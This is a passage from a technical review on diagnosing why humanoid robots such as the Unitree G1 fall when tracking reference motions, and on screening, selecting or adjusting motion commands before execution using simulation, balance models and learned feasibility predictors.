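The replay should use the saved starting state, the same random numbers and the exact reference that the tracker received. This time, the simulator saves every joint torque, contact force and foot position. If the robot doesn't fall again, the team probably failed to save something that affected the fall, and should find out what it was before continuing.

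The next run removes the sensor errors, delays and pushes. If the same tracker completes the motion, the command is feasible from that state, and the weakness is in how the tracker handles those disturbances.

The starting state alone can determine whether a controller succeeds. In *Retargeting Matters*, Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025) trained separate trackers for a simulated G1 on four conversions of the same turning movement. Every run began with the robot in its default standing pose. When the reference started at its first frame, the four trackers succeeded in 14%, 47%, 86% and 100% of runs. When it started 49 frames later, all four succeeded in at least 99% of runs.

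The trackers and the rest of the motion had not changed, so the problem was getting from the standing pose into the first frame. A team can check for this problem by running the command from a dozen saved states, some with both feet planted and some in mid-step, or by adding a one-second transition into the first pose. If the tracker then succeeds, the later part of the motion is feasible from the states the tracker passed through. The original fall still counts as a fault if the deployed system could send the command from the original state.

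### Check joints and torques

The simplest checks need no simulation. Software compares every joint angle and speed in the reference with the robot's limits and looks for limbs that pass through each other. A violation proves that no controller can follow the reference exactly, but it doesn't matter if it is smaller than the test's allowed error. Clipping the reference to the limits and rerunning the test shows whether the violation caused the fall.

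Torque limits take more work to check. *Inverse dynamics* calculates the torques and ground forces needed to produce a given motion. A G1 on one flat foot has 35 equations of motion, one for each of its 29 joints and six for the movement of the whole body. It also has 35 unknowns, the 29 joint torques and six components of force and moment at the foot, so each motion has exactly one solution. With both feet flat there are 41 unknowns, so the legs can share the load in many ways, and the team has to check whether any of them keeps every torque within its limit. If none does, the robot cannot follow that exact motion with those contacts.

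The torques recorded during the fall are weaker evidence, because a tipping robot often drives its motors to their limits while trying to recover, regardless of why it started to tip.

### Check balance with the zero-moment point

Because feet can't pull on the floor, the ground force has to act somewhere inside the support area, which is the area under and between the feet. Reher and Ames (2020), in *Dynamic Walking*, review a standard test based on this fact. The *zero-moment point* is the point on the ground where the ground force must act so that it has no tendency to tip the robot. In the simplest model, its position is

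p = x − (z/g) a

where x is the horizontal position of the robot's centre of mass, z is its height, a is its horizontal acceleration and g is 9.81 m/s². When the robot accelerates forwards, the point moves back towards the heels.

Suppose that the centre of mass is 0.7 m above the floor and a reference accelerates it forwards at 1.5 m/s². The zero-moment point shifts back by

(0.7 / 9.81) × 1.5 = 0.107 m

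If the heels end an illustrative 0.12 m behind the centre of mass, the robot can do this with about a centimetre to spare.

Playing the clip 1.3 times faster multiplies the acceleration by 1.3², or 1.69, to give 2.535 m/s². The shift becomes 0.181 m, so the ground force would have to act 6 cm behind the heels. The robot has no contact with the ground there, so it would start to tip backwards. In this example, any speed-up of more than about 6% puts the required force behind the heels.

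### What the balance check assumes

*Inverted pendulum* models like this one treat the robot as a weight on top of a leg. *Capturability-based Pattern Generation for Walking with Variable Height* (2018) states that the linear version assumes a constant centre-of-mass height and constant angular momentum about the centre of mass. The example also assumes level ground, stationary feet, enough friction, and no outside forces.

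The height assumption is wrong for a crouch. If the centre of mass accelerates downwards at 1 m/s², the feet carry less weight, and g in the formula becomes 8.81. The original clip then shifts the point by 0.119 m instead of 0.107 m, which uses almost all of the margin. Upward acceleration reduces the shift, but even at 2 m/s² the faster clip needs 0.150 m, which is still too much.

Swinging the arms or trunk can also help, because it changes the robot's angular momentum. For a 35 kg robot, making up the missing 6 cm takes a torque of about 21 newton-metres. The robot can produce this only briefly, because its arms and trunk soon reach the end of their travel.

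Friction sets a separate limit, since the feet slip unless the horizontal force divided by the vertical force stays below the friction coefficient. In the faster clip this ratio is 2.535/9.81, or 0.26, so the feet would not slip on a floor with a coefficient of 0.3.

Loads also change where a foot must land. Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues (2026) calculate in *HULK* that to balance a horizontal force f at height h, the foot must land hf/(mg) further out, where m is the robot's mass. For a 35 kg robot, a 20-newton pull at a height of 0.8 m adds nearly 5 cm. A reference motion that is safe with empty hands may therefore be unsafe when the robot is pulling a drawer.

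A violation in the simple model justifies doing the full calculation, with the real changes in height and angular momentum. If that calculation also puts the ground force outside the support area by more than the allowed error could explain, no controller can follow that reference with the feet in those places.

### Why a step can save the robot

Even then, the robot doesn't have to fall, because it can move its feet. Reher and Ames call the zero-moment-point criterion conservative. They describe steady walking as stable from one footstrike to the next, though not at each instant.

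The *capture point* is roughly where the robot has to step to come to rest. In the same simple model it is

r = x + v√(z/g)

where v is the horizontal speed of the centre of mass. If the robot in the example is tipping backwards at 0.6 m/s, the capture point is 0.16 m behind its centre of mass. The heels end at 0.12 m, so the robot cannot stop without stepping, at least under these assumptions.

The capture point keeps moving away while the foot is in the air, so a longer delay requires a longer step. If the ground force stays at the heels, the distance between the heels and the capture point roughly triples in 0.3 seconds, from 4 to 12 cm. The new foothold then has to reach about 24 cm behind where the centre of mass started. *Torque-Controlled Stepping-Strategy Push Recovery* (2017) applies a version of this model, with a foot of realistic size, to help the iCub humanoid recover from pushes.

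If the reference keeps both feet planted, the tracker has to depart from it to take a recovery step. A balance violation can therefore prove that the robot cannot follow the reference exactly, even when a better tracker would keep it standing. The team should record both the fault in the reference and the chance to improve the tracker.

### Look for contacts that cannot exist

Some references fail for simpler reasons, such as feet that hover. Liao, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *SuperMimic*, check for these automatically before training. They flag a clip for the G1 if any of these is true:

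- the lowest part of the body stays more than 20 cm above the floor for at least 0.6 seconds
- a part of the body goes more than 12 cm below the floor, or more than 8 cm below it for over 80% of the clip
- both feet hover more than 2 cm above the floor for at least half a second while the robot is upright and nearly still

The last condition excludes real jumps, because a jumping robot isn't still. The first mostly catches motions recorded on a box or platform.

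A search of the clip names for words such as "stair" and "ladder" removed 12,553 clips, and the filter then removed only 153 more. The thresholds suit this robot and this collection. A clip that passes the filter may still be impossible because of balance or torque.

### Repair the conversion

A reference motion can have a flaw that didn't cause the fall. Converting the same human movement by another method, then running the same tracker from the same state, can test whether the flaw was the cause. The pick-up search uses no human motion, so the conversion to test there is from nine numbers to joint angles.

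The best controlled evidence on conversion comes from Araújo and colleagues, who compared four conversions to the G1 of 21 clips from LAFAN1, lasting from five seconds to about two minutes. They made three of these with two existing open methods, PHC and ProtoMotions, and their own General Motion Retargeting (GMR), which scales each part of the body separately before solving for the joint angles. The fourth came from the manufacturer, Unitree, which had released its conversions without the method.

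They trained one tracker for each combination of clip and conversion, 84 in all, using the BeyondMimic training set-up without tuning for individual motions. They tested each tracker 100 times in MuJoCo, with realistic timing errors and noisy estimates of the robot's state. A run failed if the height or orientation of the robot's main body strayed too far from the reference.

For 14 of the 21 clips, the conversion made almost no difference. The table shows success rates in the MuJoCo test for the four clips it affected most.

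| Clip | PHC | ProtoMotions | GMR | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dance 2 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dance 5 | 100% | 100% | 51% | 100% |
| Run, stop and go | 74% | 26% | 100% | 100% |

Three of the four versions of the first dance show that the robot can do it, but a team with only the PHC version could easily conclude that it can't. In PHC's versions of the two failed dances, parts of the body sank into the ground, by 60 cm in one case. PHC's version of another two-minute dance worked, so length alone was not the problem. In the ProtoMotions run, the legs passed through each other. GMR's one bad result came from sudden jumps in the waist angle. Every open method failed at least once, so a team should try more than one before it gives up on a movement.

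The study used only one robot and one source of motion, and the researchers were testing their own method against others. They replaced PHC's height correction because it left some motions floating by 30 cm or more, and their replacement may have contributed to the sinking. Each tracker trained on the version it later followed, so the results don't separate how feasible a reference is from how easily a tracker can learn it. A general tracker such as SONIC might react differently to the same flaws.

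Prompts that have caused falls can also become usable with a different converter, as the earlier SONIC tests showed.

### Rebuild the reference in the simulator

A better geometric conversion can still ignore forces, so *OmniTrack* first runs the reference through a physics simulation. It trains a helper policy to follow the flawed reference under the real robot's torque limits. This policy receives the full state of the simulation, including the robot's exact position, velocity and contacts. The simulator records the robot's motion, and this recording becomes the new reference. A second policy, which receives only what the physical robot can sense, then learns to follow it.

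Before this step, parts of the robot passed through the ground or each other for 20.3% of the time in Unitree's version of LAFAN1 and 67.7% of the time in a set of AMASS motions converted with GMR. So even GMR, which did well in the comparison above, leaves many small flaws. Rebuilding the motions reduced both figures to zero and moved joint positions by an average of 21 mm in the first set and 16 mm in the second.

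Rebuilding the references also helped training. With all 40 LAFAN1 clips and random pushes, the tracker succeeded in 92.6% of episodes with rebuilt references and 88.2% with the originals. The researchers scored both against the original motion. On a subset of 24 difficult motion episodes, the full method reached 84.8%, while three other training methods that used the original references reached 67% to 70%.

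These gains don't show how much a rebuilt reference would help an existing tracker, because each tracker was trained and tested on the same type of reference. To diagnose a fall, the team would have to run the unmodified tracker on both the original and the rebuilt reference. If the tracker completes only the rebuilt one, the original reference was at fault. If it falls on both, the tracker is the weak part, because the simulated robot has already performed the rebuilt motion. Even then, the helper had perfect information, so its success doesn't prove that a controller with ordinary sensors could do the same.

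The team also has to check that the rebuilt motion still accomplishes the original task. Even if the motion shifts by only 21 mm on average, the hand could stop 15 cm above the object. Similarly, a helper can make a dangerous squat safe by making it so shallow that it is barely a squat.

A repair can also fail because it follows the old joint angles too closely. Roux and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find joint targets that reproduce a human movement in simulation. On the H1-2, a human-sized Unitree robot, they varied how strongly the search had to match the joint angles from a geometric conversion. The pelvis strayed more than 50 cm from its reference in 1.7% of runs with no such requirement and in 91.5% with the strongest one. The robot, solver and target positions stayed the same, so the requirement to match those angles caused the increase.

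### Try another controller

If the robot still falls with the repaired reference, or the original reference has no visible flaw, the remaining test is to try a different controller. Both controllers must use the same reference, starting state, simulator, robot limits and failure rule.

Liao, Shao and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind. Their tracker, SuperMimic, learns with the help of a neural network that imitates the simulator. They tested SuperMimic and the released SONIC tracker on 129,514 motions with a simulated G1. Each tracker attempted each motion once, without noise and with a friction coefficient of 1.0. A motion failed if the pelvis was more than 25 cm from its reference height or if its tilt error exceeded a limit, which was about 78° when the reference was upright.

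| Group of motions | Number | SONIC failures | SuperMimic failures, 3 hours of training on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | 44 | 44 | 1 |
| Side rolls | 22 | 22 | 2 |
| One dance routine | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Crossed legs | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Broad jumps | 24 | 15 | 0 |
| Lying, resting and standing up | 99 | 28 | 8 |
| "Fire-in-the-hole" turns | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| All other motions | 129,287 | 50 | 11 |

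SONIC failed on 179 of the 129,514 motions, or 0.14%, including every flip and every side roll. After 9.8 hours of training on two GPUs, SuperMimic failed on none, so the simulated G1 can perform these motions to within the allowed error. A search that kept finding flips that SONIC fails could therefore wrongly suggest that the G1 cannot flip. SuperMimic also performed a side roll, a 90° flip and a 360° flip on a physical G1, though the researchers give no success rates for those.

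Repeated failure on a command is weak evidence that the command is impossible. SONIC failed on three of the turns, and so did SuperMimic after three hours of training, but more training fixed all of SuperMimic's failures.

Both trackers had trained on these motions, so the comparison measures how well each one learned them and does not test new movements. SuperMimic had also trained with the failure rule used here, which may favour it, and each tracker used its own motor settings. A failure is not always a fall, because a robot that stays upright during a flip breaks the tilt limit. The counts are good evidence that these motions are feasible, but they don't show how often SONIC fell.

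If no other tracker is available, the team can train one on the failed motion alone, as Araújo and colleagues did with each of their clips. It can also search for joint targets directly. Roux and colleagues needed about 45 seconds on one H100 graphics processor for each second of G1 motion, so a five-second clip would take about four minutes. If the search succeeds, the team has a sequence of joint targets that works in the simulator, though possibly only from that exact starting state.

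A failed search is less conclusive than a successful one, because the method samples possible solutions and isn't guaranteed to find the best one. Most of the method's failures also weren't falls. On clips that were too fast, the simulated robot kept its balance but drifted away from the reference. Staying upright and arriving late may be the best any tracker can do on such a clip.

### Reaching a verdict

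Some falls have more than one cause. For example, hovering feet in a reference motion may make one tracker fall but not another. The team would then both repair the conversion and train the weaker tracker. It should keep unresolved cases in its results, because dropping them would make the causes look better understood than they are.

| Verdict | Evidence required | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
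| Impossible command | A full calculation of joint limits, torque, balance or contact shows that no controller could stay within the allowed error from this state | Many failed runs, or a violation in the simple pendulum model |
| Bad conversion | The same tracker falls on the first version but reliably completes a new conversion that still serves the movement's purpose | A visible flaw in the reference, or a new version that avoids the difficult part |
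| Controller weakness | Another controller completes the same reference from the same state, with the same robot limits, simulator and failure rule | A success with stronger motors, an easier start or a looser rule |
| Unresolved | No calculation rules the command out, and no controller tried so far has completed it | None needed, but the team should record which conversions and controllers it tried |

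## Checking and changing commands before the robot executes them

Software above the tracker can check each new command before the robot executes it, then change or refuse it. The strongest evidence for this approach comes from tests of text-generated motions on simulated and physical Unitree G1 robots. Each motion is generated in full before the robot moves, so there is time to simulate it first. Live commands leave much less time for checking, and some of the evidence about them comes from a four-legged robot.

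### Four ways to respond

If a check flags a command as doubtful, the software can reject it, change it, choose another candidate, or switch to a fallback such as slowing to a stop.

| Response | Information it needs | Time it needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | A score for the command and a threshold | Milliseconds to check joint limits, or about three seconds of computing to simulate a five-second motion | The robot does not do the task |
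| Choose another candidate | Several complete motions for the same request, with a score for each | Usually seconds | Every candidate may have the same fault |
| Alter | A model of which changes make the command safer, and a list of what the task can't do without | Under a millisecond for a small change of posture, or hundreds of milliseconds to search for new footsteps | The robot may no longer do what the person asked |
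| Switch to a fallback | The robot's present state, and a fallback that works from it | One control step, if the switch comes early enough | The fallback interrupts the task and can itself cause a fall |

Rejecting a command is simple only before the robot starts moving, when it can stay standing. A robot in mid-stride still needs a target for its next step, so software that rejects a command then must also supply a fallback.

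### Simulating several motions and keeping the best

Memmesheimer and Behnke ran their SONIC tests as part of a selection method called sample-simulate-select, which works like this:

1. A text-to-motion generator called MoMask produces eight motions from one description, or prompt, using different random numbers.
2. Software retargets each motion to the G1.
3. The unmodified SONIC tracker runs each motion in simulation.
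4. A gate grades each rollout. The grade is "reject" if the robot fell, "caution" if the first pose is more than 0.6 radian from standing or any joint moves faster than 8 radians per second, and "pass" otherwise.
5. The software keeps the motion with the best grade, and breaks ties by choosing the lowest average joint error.

The method requires no training. Each candidate motion takes about one second to generate, 15 seconds of processor time to retarget, and three seconds to simulate. Eight candidates therefore take about 150 seconds of computing, though they can run in parallel.

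The simulator gives the same result every time, so the method always finds a motion that keeps the robot upright if any of the eight does. Its success rate therefore measures how often the generator, retargeting and tracker together produce at least one such motion among the eight.

On 200 prompts from HumanML3D, a collection of captioned human motions, the robot stayed upright for 83.5% of prompts with the first motion and 89.5% with the best of eight. The number of prompts with a "pass" rose from 33 to 85. On the complete test set of 4,184 prompts, the upright rate rose from 80.5% to 89.5%, and passes rose from 704 to 1,680. The gate rejected 462 of these prompts, although the robot failed to stay upright on only 438. Memmesheimer and Behnke do not explain the difference.

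The benefit depended on the kind of motion. The last column below shows the result of choosing from 16 candidates, made by retargeting each of the eight generated motions in two ways.

| Kind of motion | Prompts | First motion upright | Best of eight | Best of 16, two retargeting methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and similar | 60 | 95.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Turning | 30 | 96.7% | 96.7% | 100% |
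| Upper body | 50 | 88.0% | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Squats and bends | 30 | 50.0% | 56.7% | 76.7% |
| Jumps and similar | 20 | 75.0% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Other | 10 | 70.0% | 90.0% | 100% |
| All | 200 | 83.5% | 89.5% | 95.0% |

Selection helped jumps most, but tests on the physical G1 showed that the robot can stay upright without performing the jump. Squats and bends improved little until the second retargeting method, GMR, supplied references with a higher pelvis. On the complete test set, the best of eight candidates also did worse on motions that lower the pelvis, staying upright for 53% of those 442 prompts and 94% of the other 3,742.

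GMR did worse on walking prompts, though. With one motion per prompt, it kept the robot upright for 83% of them, compared with 95% for the original method. Combining the methods helped because they failed on different motions. Retargeting one generated motion with both methods gave an upright result for 91.0% of prompts, slightly more than retargeting eight motions with one method, and took far less computing.

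### Why drawing another motion often fails

Drawing more motions for the same prompt would be a powerful remedy if each one had an independent chance of falling. In the simulations, 282 of the 1,600 motions ended in a fall, or 17.6%. If the falls were independent, the chance that all eight motions for a prompt would fall is

0.176⁸ ≈ 0.0000009

All eight motions fell for 21 of the 200 prompts. If every motion had the same independent chance of falling, this would happen about once in a million prompts, so the expected number among 200 prompts would be about 0.0002. The 21 prompts account for 168 of the 282 falls, and only 8% of the motions for the other 179 prompts fell.

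If the robot falls on the first motion for a prompt, it is more likely to fall on other motions for that prompt. The robot fell on the first motion for 33 prompts, and seven more attempts at each produced a motion without a fall for only 12 of them. If falls were independent, seven more attempts would almost certainly have produced at least one such motion for all 33. On the complete test set, further attempts succeeded for a little under half of the prompts whose first motion ended in a fall.

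About three quarters of the improvement came within the first four motions. So roughly 24 prompts had failed four times in a row, and only about three of them succeeded with the remaining four motions. After four falls, it makes more sense to change something other than the random numbers, such as the retargeting method or the wording, or to reject the prompt.

### A good predictor can still choose badly

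Simulating every candidate takes time, so Memmesheimer and Behnke also tried to predict falls from the generated motion alone. Their risk score averages six features, including how far the trunk leans, how low the pelvis goes and how fast the joints move.

In a random pair of one motion that fell and one that stayed upright, the motion that fell had the higher risk score about 90% of the time. But choosing the motion with the lowest score for each prompt raised the upright rate only from 83.5% to 85.0%, a quarter of the gain achieved with simulation. On the complete test set, the upright rate reached 84.5%, a little under half of the possible gain.

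Most random pairs come from different prompts, such as a wave with a nearly upright trunk and a deep bend with a large lean, so a verifier can easily separate them by trunk lean. A selector, however, has to compare eight versions of the same bend, all with similar leans. A team should therefore test how well a verifier ranks candidates for the same request, even if its overall accuracy is high.

### What happened on the physical robot

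All 177 motions that Memmesheimer and Behnke selected for the physical G1 finished with the robot standing, but those motions had already passed several screens. The gate rejected 21 of the 200 prompts, and a requirement that the pelvis stay at least 0.5 m high throughout the simulation removed two kneeling motions.

The researchers ran each of the remaining 177 motions once, starting with the lowest-risk ones. Software added a three-second transition from the standing pose into the motion and a two-second transition back, so the robot never had to move abruptly to a distant first pose. A gantry was ready to catch the robot if it fell. The operator judged 21 runs unstable, either because the robot wobbled or because it didn't perform the requested motion, but the gantry never took any weight in those runs. The researchers later removed the gantry and repeated some of the motions they judged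 safe, and the robot again finished standing.

The 95% interval for the success rate of such screened motions has a lower bound of about 98%. But the robot executed 177 of the 200 original requests, or 88.5%.

The result also gives little evidence of how many good motions the gate refused, because the robot attempted only the two kneeling motions from the refused set. It lowered itself unsteadily in both and did not recover, which supports a height limit of about 0.5 m for this system. The 92 "caution" motions finished as reliably as the 85 "pass" motions, so the caution limits may be stricter than necessary, at least with the added transitions.

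The simulation predicted the robot's behaviour well. Across 134 motions with usable logs, the average joint error was 0.115 radians in simulation and 0.114 on the robot. Runs that looked unstable on the robot tended to tilt more in simulation, so a limit on simulated tilt could give an extra warning.

### Training a network to predict the simulation

The alternative to simulating every candidate is to train a neural network on past simulations. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TEXEDO*, trained one on rollouts of SONIC. The network takes only the reference motion as input and estimates how well SONIC would execute it. Its training score for each rollout is

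Q = y(1 + αd)/(1 + α) + (1 − y)βgd

Here y is 1 if the tracker reaches the end of the motion while staying within set limits on height and tilt, and 0 otherwise. The quantity d measures tracking quality from 0 to 1, based on errors in speed and acceleration, and g is the fraction of the motion completed before the run ended. The constants are α = 0.4 and β = 0.6.

With these constants, every success scores between 0.71 and 1, and every failure between 0 and 0.6. For example, a success with mediocre tracking (d = 0.5) scores 0.86, while a failure that tracked well (d = 0.9) for 80% of the motion scores 0.43. Failures still get different scores, so the network can learn which failed motion came closest to working.

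For a new motion, the network predicts y, d and g and puts the predictions into the same formula. TEXEDO then chooses in two stages:

1. It draws 32 motions and discards those with a predicted score of 0.8 or less.
2. Among the rest, it chooses the motion that best matches the prompt, according to another network trained on pairs of texts and robot motions.

A score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of success. A motion with d = 0.9 and g = 0.5 passes the filter if its predicted y is as low as 0.76, while a motion certain to succeed fails if d is below 0.3.

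If no motion passes, which happened for 1.18% of test prompts, TEXEDO uses the motion with the highest feasibility score. This rule makes sense for comparing methods in simulation, but a physical robot that is standing safely could reject the prompt instead.

On an A100 graphics processor, the feasibility network takes about 15 milliseconds to score 32 motions, and the text network takes 12. Generating the motions takes 2.6 seconds, and the whole process takes about 3.5 seconds.

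The network also ranks candidates for the same prompt fairly well. Cao and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.66 with the simulator, which implies that the two order roughly 83% of pairs the same way. This suggests that the simple risk score above failed because of its six features, and that a verifier doesn't always need to run a physics simulation. But the two tests used different generators, so they don't compare the verifiers directly.

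### The safest motion may be the wrong one

The table below compares four ways of choosing a motion in simulation. Two vision-language models scored how well videos of the robot matched the prompts, from 1 to 10.

| Method of choosing | Tracker success | Match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One motion, no selection | 87.3% | 5.72 |
| Highest feasibility score of 32 | 99.0% | 4.92 |
| Best text match of 32 | 88.5% | 6.11 |
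| TEXEDO's filter, then best text match | 98.4% | 6.05 |

Choosing motions only for feasibility nearly eliminated failures, but the motions matched their prompts worse than they did without any selection. The easiest motions to track tend to be cautious ones that leave out part of the request. Filtering for feasibility first and then choosing the motion closest in meaning to the prompt kept nearly all of the reduction in failures and nearly all of the improvement in prompt matching.

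The loss of meaning also depends on the generator. Cao and colleagues applied the same networks to Kimodo, a generator the networks had not been trained on. With Kimodo, choosing only for feasibility slightly improved the match, from 4.82 to 5.02. The full method raised the match to 5.38 and success from 93.7% to 95.4%.

On a physical G1, the motions TEXEDO selected succeeded for all 30 prompts, which covered walking, gestures and combinations of the two. With 30 trials, the 95% interval for the success rate has a lower bound of about 89%.

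Improving the motion generator may help more than choosing better among its outputs. TEXEDO's generator was trained on motions already retargeted to the G1. When Memmesheimer and Behnke ran it on their 200 prompts, the robot stayed upright on the first motion for 97.0% of them, and choosing the best of eight added only one percentage point. For squats and bends, the robot stayed upright for 93% of prompts with the best of eight.

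Part of that gain may come from shallower squats. In this category, the robot's pelvis went down to 0.55 m with TEXEDO's generator and 0.35 m with MoMask. The automatic text score showed no loss of meaning, but it's a weak test here. It matched the robot's executed motion to the right caption out of 32 only 8% to 9% of the time for either generator, compared with 3% by chance. A direct check of the hand's height would be more useful for a robot that has to pick something off the floor.

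A learned verifier is also specific to one tracker. If engineers retrain the tracker, they have to rerun the reference motions and update the verifier, or the verifier may keep rejecting motions that the new tracker can follow.

### Checking the prompt before the motion

*SafeFlow* (2026) does part of the check earlier, by guiding the generator towards motions that the robot can physically execute. It also adds a three-stage gate to catch unfamiliar prompts and unstable generation, and aims to run fast enough for live control of a G1 from text.

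Memmesheimer and Behnke found that failures cluster by prompt. If almost every motion for a prompt will fail, refusing the prompt saves the time needed to generate and simulate eight of them. A check for unfamiliar prompts can supplement a check of the motion but can't replace it, because an unfamiliar prompt can still produce an easy walk and an ordinary request to squat can produce a fall.

### Adjusting an operator's commands

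Sample-simulate-select can't be used in live control, because it needs the complete motion and several seconds of computing. An operator may reach for a shelf and then change direction, so the complete motion doesn't exist yet. A tracker running at 50 Hz also needs a new target every 20 milliseconds.

McCrory, Orsolino and colleagues (2025), in *Stability-Aware Retargeting for Humanoid Multi-Contact Teleoperation*, present a method that adjusts the operator's command while the robot moves. They tested it on a humanoid that braces one hand against a wall while the other hand reaches for an object. The robot has hydraulic legs and weaker electric arms, so leaning on an arm can use up the arm's available torque.

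The software calculates where the robot's centre of mass can be without the robot tipping, slipping or exceeding a torque limit. For a centre of mass at c, it looks for contact forces f_k at positions p_k that satisfy

Σ f_k = −mg and Σ p_k × f_k = −c × (mg)

Here m is the robot's mass and g is the gravity vector. The forces must also stay within friction and joint torque limits. The horizontal positions of c for which such forces exist form a region, and the *stability margin* is the distance from the centre of mass to its nearest edge.

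The operator moves the centre of mass with a joystick, and the software keeps the margin at 4 cm or more. The software can also enlarge the region. Before the bracing hand touches the wall, it may shift the contact point. Afterwards, it may change the pelvis, the chest, the body height or the angle of the bracing hand. It does not move the grasping hand, because that could ruin the task.

Updating the region takes 79 microseconds on average, and finding the best direction for a posture change takes 334 microseconds. Both fit easily within a 20-millisecond control step.

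McCrory and colleagues recorded an operator's inputs and replayed them with and without the adjustments. In three simulated scenes, adjusting both posture and contact raised the average margin by 27%, adjusting posture alone raised it by 20%, and adjusting contact alone lowered it by 3%. On the physical robot, the adjustments raised the average margin by 7% and the average unused joint torque by 12.6%. In simulation, the robot could generally withstand a harder push when the margin was larger.

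The researchers measured margins and pushes but not how often bad commands made the robot fall. The calculation treats the robot as almost still, so it suits slow bracing better than fast reaching or walking. The method does not use a learned tracker. When a robot stands on flat ground without using its hands for support, changing its posture often does not change the region, so most of the protection for the pick-up crouch would come from keeping the centre of mass over the feet.

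### Generating a feasible reference from the start

For velocity commands, the software can create a reference that accounts for the robot's limits from the start. *FORGE* (Ghansah, An and colleagues, 2026) trained one network to turn velocity commands into whole-body references and another to track them. Both run at 50 Hz on a G1.

The reference generator was trained in a simplified simulator that treats the robot's mass as one rigid block. The feet can push on the ground only when they touch it, and software calculates the joint angles from the positions of the body, hands and feet. Training penalised joint-limit violations, self-collisions and high leg torques. The torque penalty rises with the sixth power of the torque, so a joint at its torque limit is penalised 64 times as much as one at half that limit.

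With the system, the physical G1 walked and ran at −2.0 to 2.8 m/s, moved sideways at up to 1.0 m/s and turned at up to 3.0 radians per second. It could also hop on one leg and move continuously between these commands. In simulation, it ran at 4.0 m/s, but Ghansah and colleagues did not attempt that speed on the physical robot because it approaches the motors' limits.

These demonstrations show that a fast generator can cover a wide range of commands, but the paper gives no fall rates and leaves comparisons with other controllers to future work, so it is unclear how many falls the generator prevents. The simplified model ignores the mass of the limbs, so a reference that is feasible in the model may not be feasible for the full robot.

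As described, the generator works from the state of its own simplified simulation, so the reference motion would continue unchanged if the physical robot stumbled. SONIC's planner behaves similarly when it continues from its previous plan.

### Avoiding collisions is a different problem

A collision filter keeps the robot away from people and objects, but avoiding collisions can conflict with preventing falls. A sudden sidestep to avoid a box may leave a humanoid unable to recover its balance, and a step taken to recover balance may land on the box.

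*Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) shows how a live check could work, though it checks for collisions. It describes a filter for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot whose controller follows commands for where to put its feet. The filter simulates the next five footsteps. If it predicts a collision, it searches for other footsteps close to the original plan, simulating 512 candidates in each of three rounds.

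The search runs about three times a second while the walking controller runs at 50 Hz. In simulated clutter, the filter greatly reduced contact with obstacles but didn't eliminate it. Most of the remaining contacts came from swinging legs or extra steps the controller took. On the physical Go2, an external computer did the planning, and all the reported runs succeeded. The filter relies on knowing the exact position of every obstacle, and Shirwatkar and colleagues offer no guarantee of safety.

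More computation sometimes made the results worse. In one version of the search, going from three rounds to six raised the planning time from 259 to 639 milliseconds and the average number of time steps in contact with an obstacle from 28.6 to 45.8. The extra rounds produced a better plan, but the robot had already moved by the time it was ready.

Delay would matter even more for a humanoid that is starting to tip, because the recovery step it needs quickly becomes longer. A fall filter that replans only three times a second would need to predict a fall well before the robot starts to tip.

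Shirwatkar and colleagues have not tested the method on humanoids, and they note that choosing footsteps cannot control movements such as twisting the torso. Bao, Li and colleagues show in *Not an Accident* (2026) that collision filters can also fail on tasks that look legitimate.

### Switching to a fallback

A fallback has to work from the robot's current state. Freezing the last pose may be safe for a robot standing on both feet, but it's a poor choice for a walking robot. At 0.8 m/s, with its centre of mass 0.7 m high, the robot's capture point is 0.21 m ahead of its centre of mass. If its toes reach only 0.15 m ahead of its centre of mass, it has to take another step to stop. A command to slow down lets the tracker take that step, but a frozen reference keeps the target foot positions fixed.

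Model predictive shielding, a method that Shirwatkar and colleagues review, makes the switch before the fallback stops working. For a humanoid, each check could work like this:

1. Simulate the next short piece of the new command.
2. From the state that results, simulate the fallback until the robot is standing still.
3. Execute the new piece only if the fallback succeeds. Otherwise, start the fallback now.

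The robot then moves only into states from which the simulated fallback still works. The protection depends on how accurate the simulation is and how good the fallback controller is. If the fallback is weak, the robot will keep stopping during movements that a better controller could have completed.

Simulation speed is the main obstacle for a tracker such as SONIC. A five-second rollout takes about three seconds on one processor core, so simulating one second ahead takes roughly 0.6 seconds, or 30 control steps. A team could run the simulations in advance from many saved states and train a network to predict whether the fallback will work. Shirwatkar and colleagues mention earlier systems that use a learned network to decide when to switch from an agile controller to a recovery controller, but warn that they remain vulnerable in unfamiliar situations.

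The fallback needs its own test, because a "stop" command that works only when the robot is already still would offer little protection. The team can interrupt ordinary walks, turns and crouches at many moments, start the fallback, and record which interruptions lead to a fall.

### Searching for commands that pass the check

Both text-to-motion evaluations used ordinary captions, not commands chosen to make the robot fall, so their success rates don't measure how well the checks would work against a search for such commands.

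A team needs to know how often its check accepts a command that causes a fall and how often it rejects one that the robot could execute. TEXEDO's network recognised 93% of failed rollouts in its test data. Suppose a check with the same detection rate also wrongly rejects 5% of safe commands, and 100 of 10,000 commands are dangerous. It would stop 93 dangerous commands and let seven through, but it would also reject 495 safe ones. About 84% of its rejections would be mistakes, so operators might be tempted to turn it off.

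To find dangerous commands that the check misses, the team can repeat its search with the check switched on and keep only commands that pass. A learned verifier reduces the amount of simulation needed, because the search can score many commands and simulate only the few that look promising. If a command scores above 0.8 but reliably makes the robot fall, both the verifier and the tracker have a fault.

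If the check is itself a full simulation, the search has to use different conditions, because with the same simulator, starting state and random numbers, the check would catch every fall the search found. The team should vary the friction, delays and starting pose within the range the real robot encounters. If a crouch passes the check at a friction coefficient of 1.0 but ends in a fall at 0.6, the check should test both values before accepting the crouch.

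## Retraining after the search

Diagnosis sorts the commands that make the robot fall by cause, and retraining the tracker can prevent only some of these falls. No published study appears to have retrained a humanoid tracker on commands found by a search. The closest evidence comes from controllers trained on difficult motions, arm movements that disturb balance, or faulty sensor readings. Most of it is from simulated humanoids, with some trials on physical Unitree robots.

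### Which failures to train on

If another controller has completed a motion under the same conditions, the tracker can train on that motion. The ordinary tracking reward works because the robot can earn it by following the reference.

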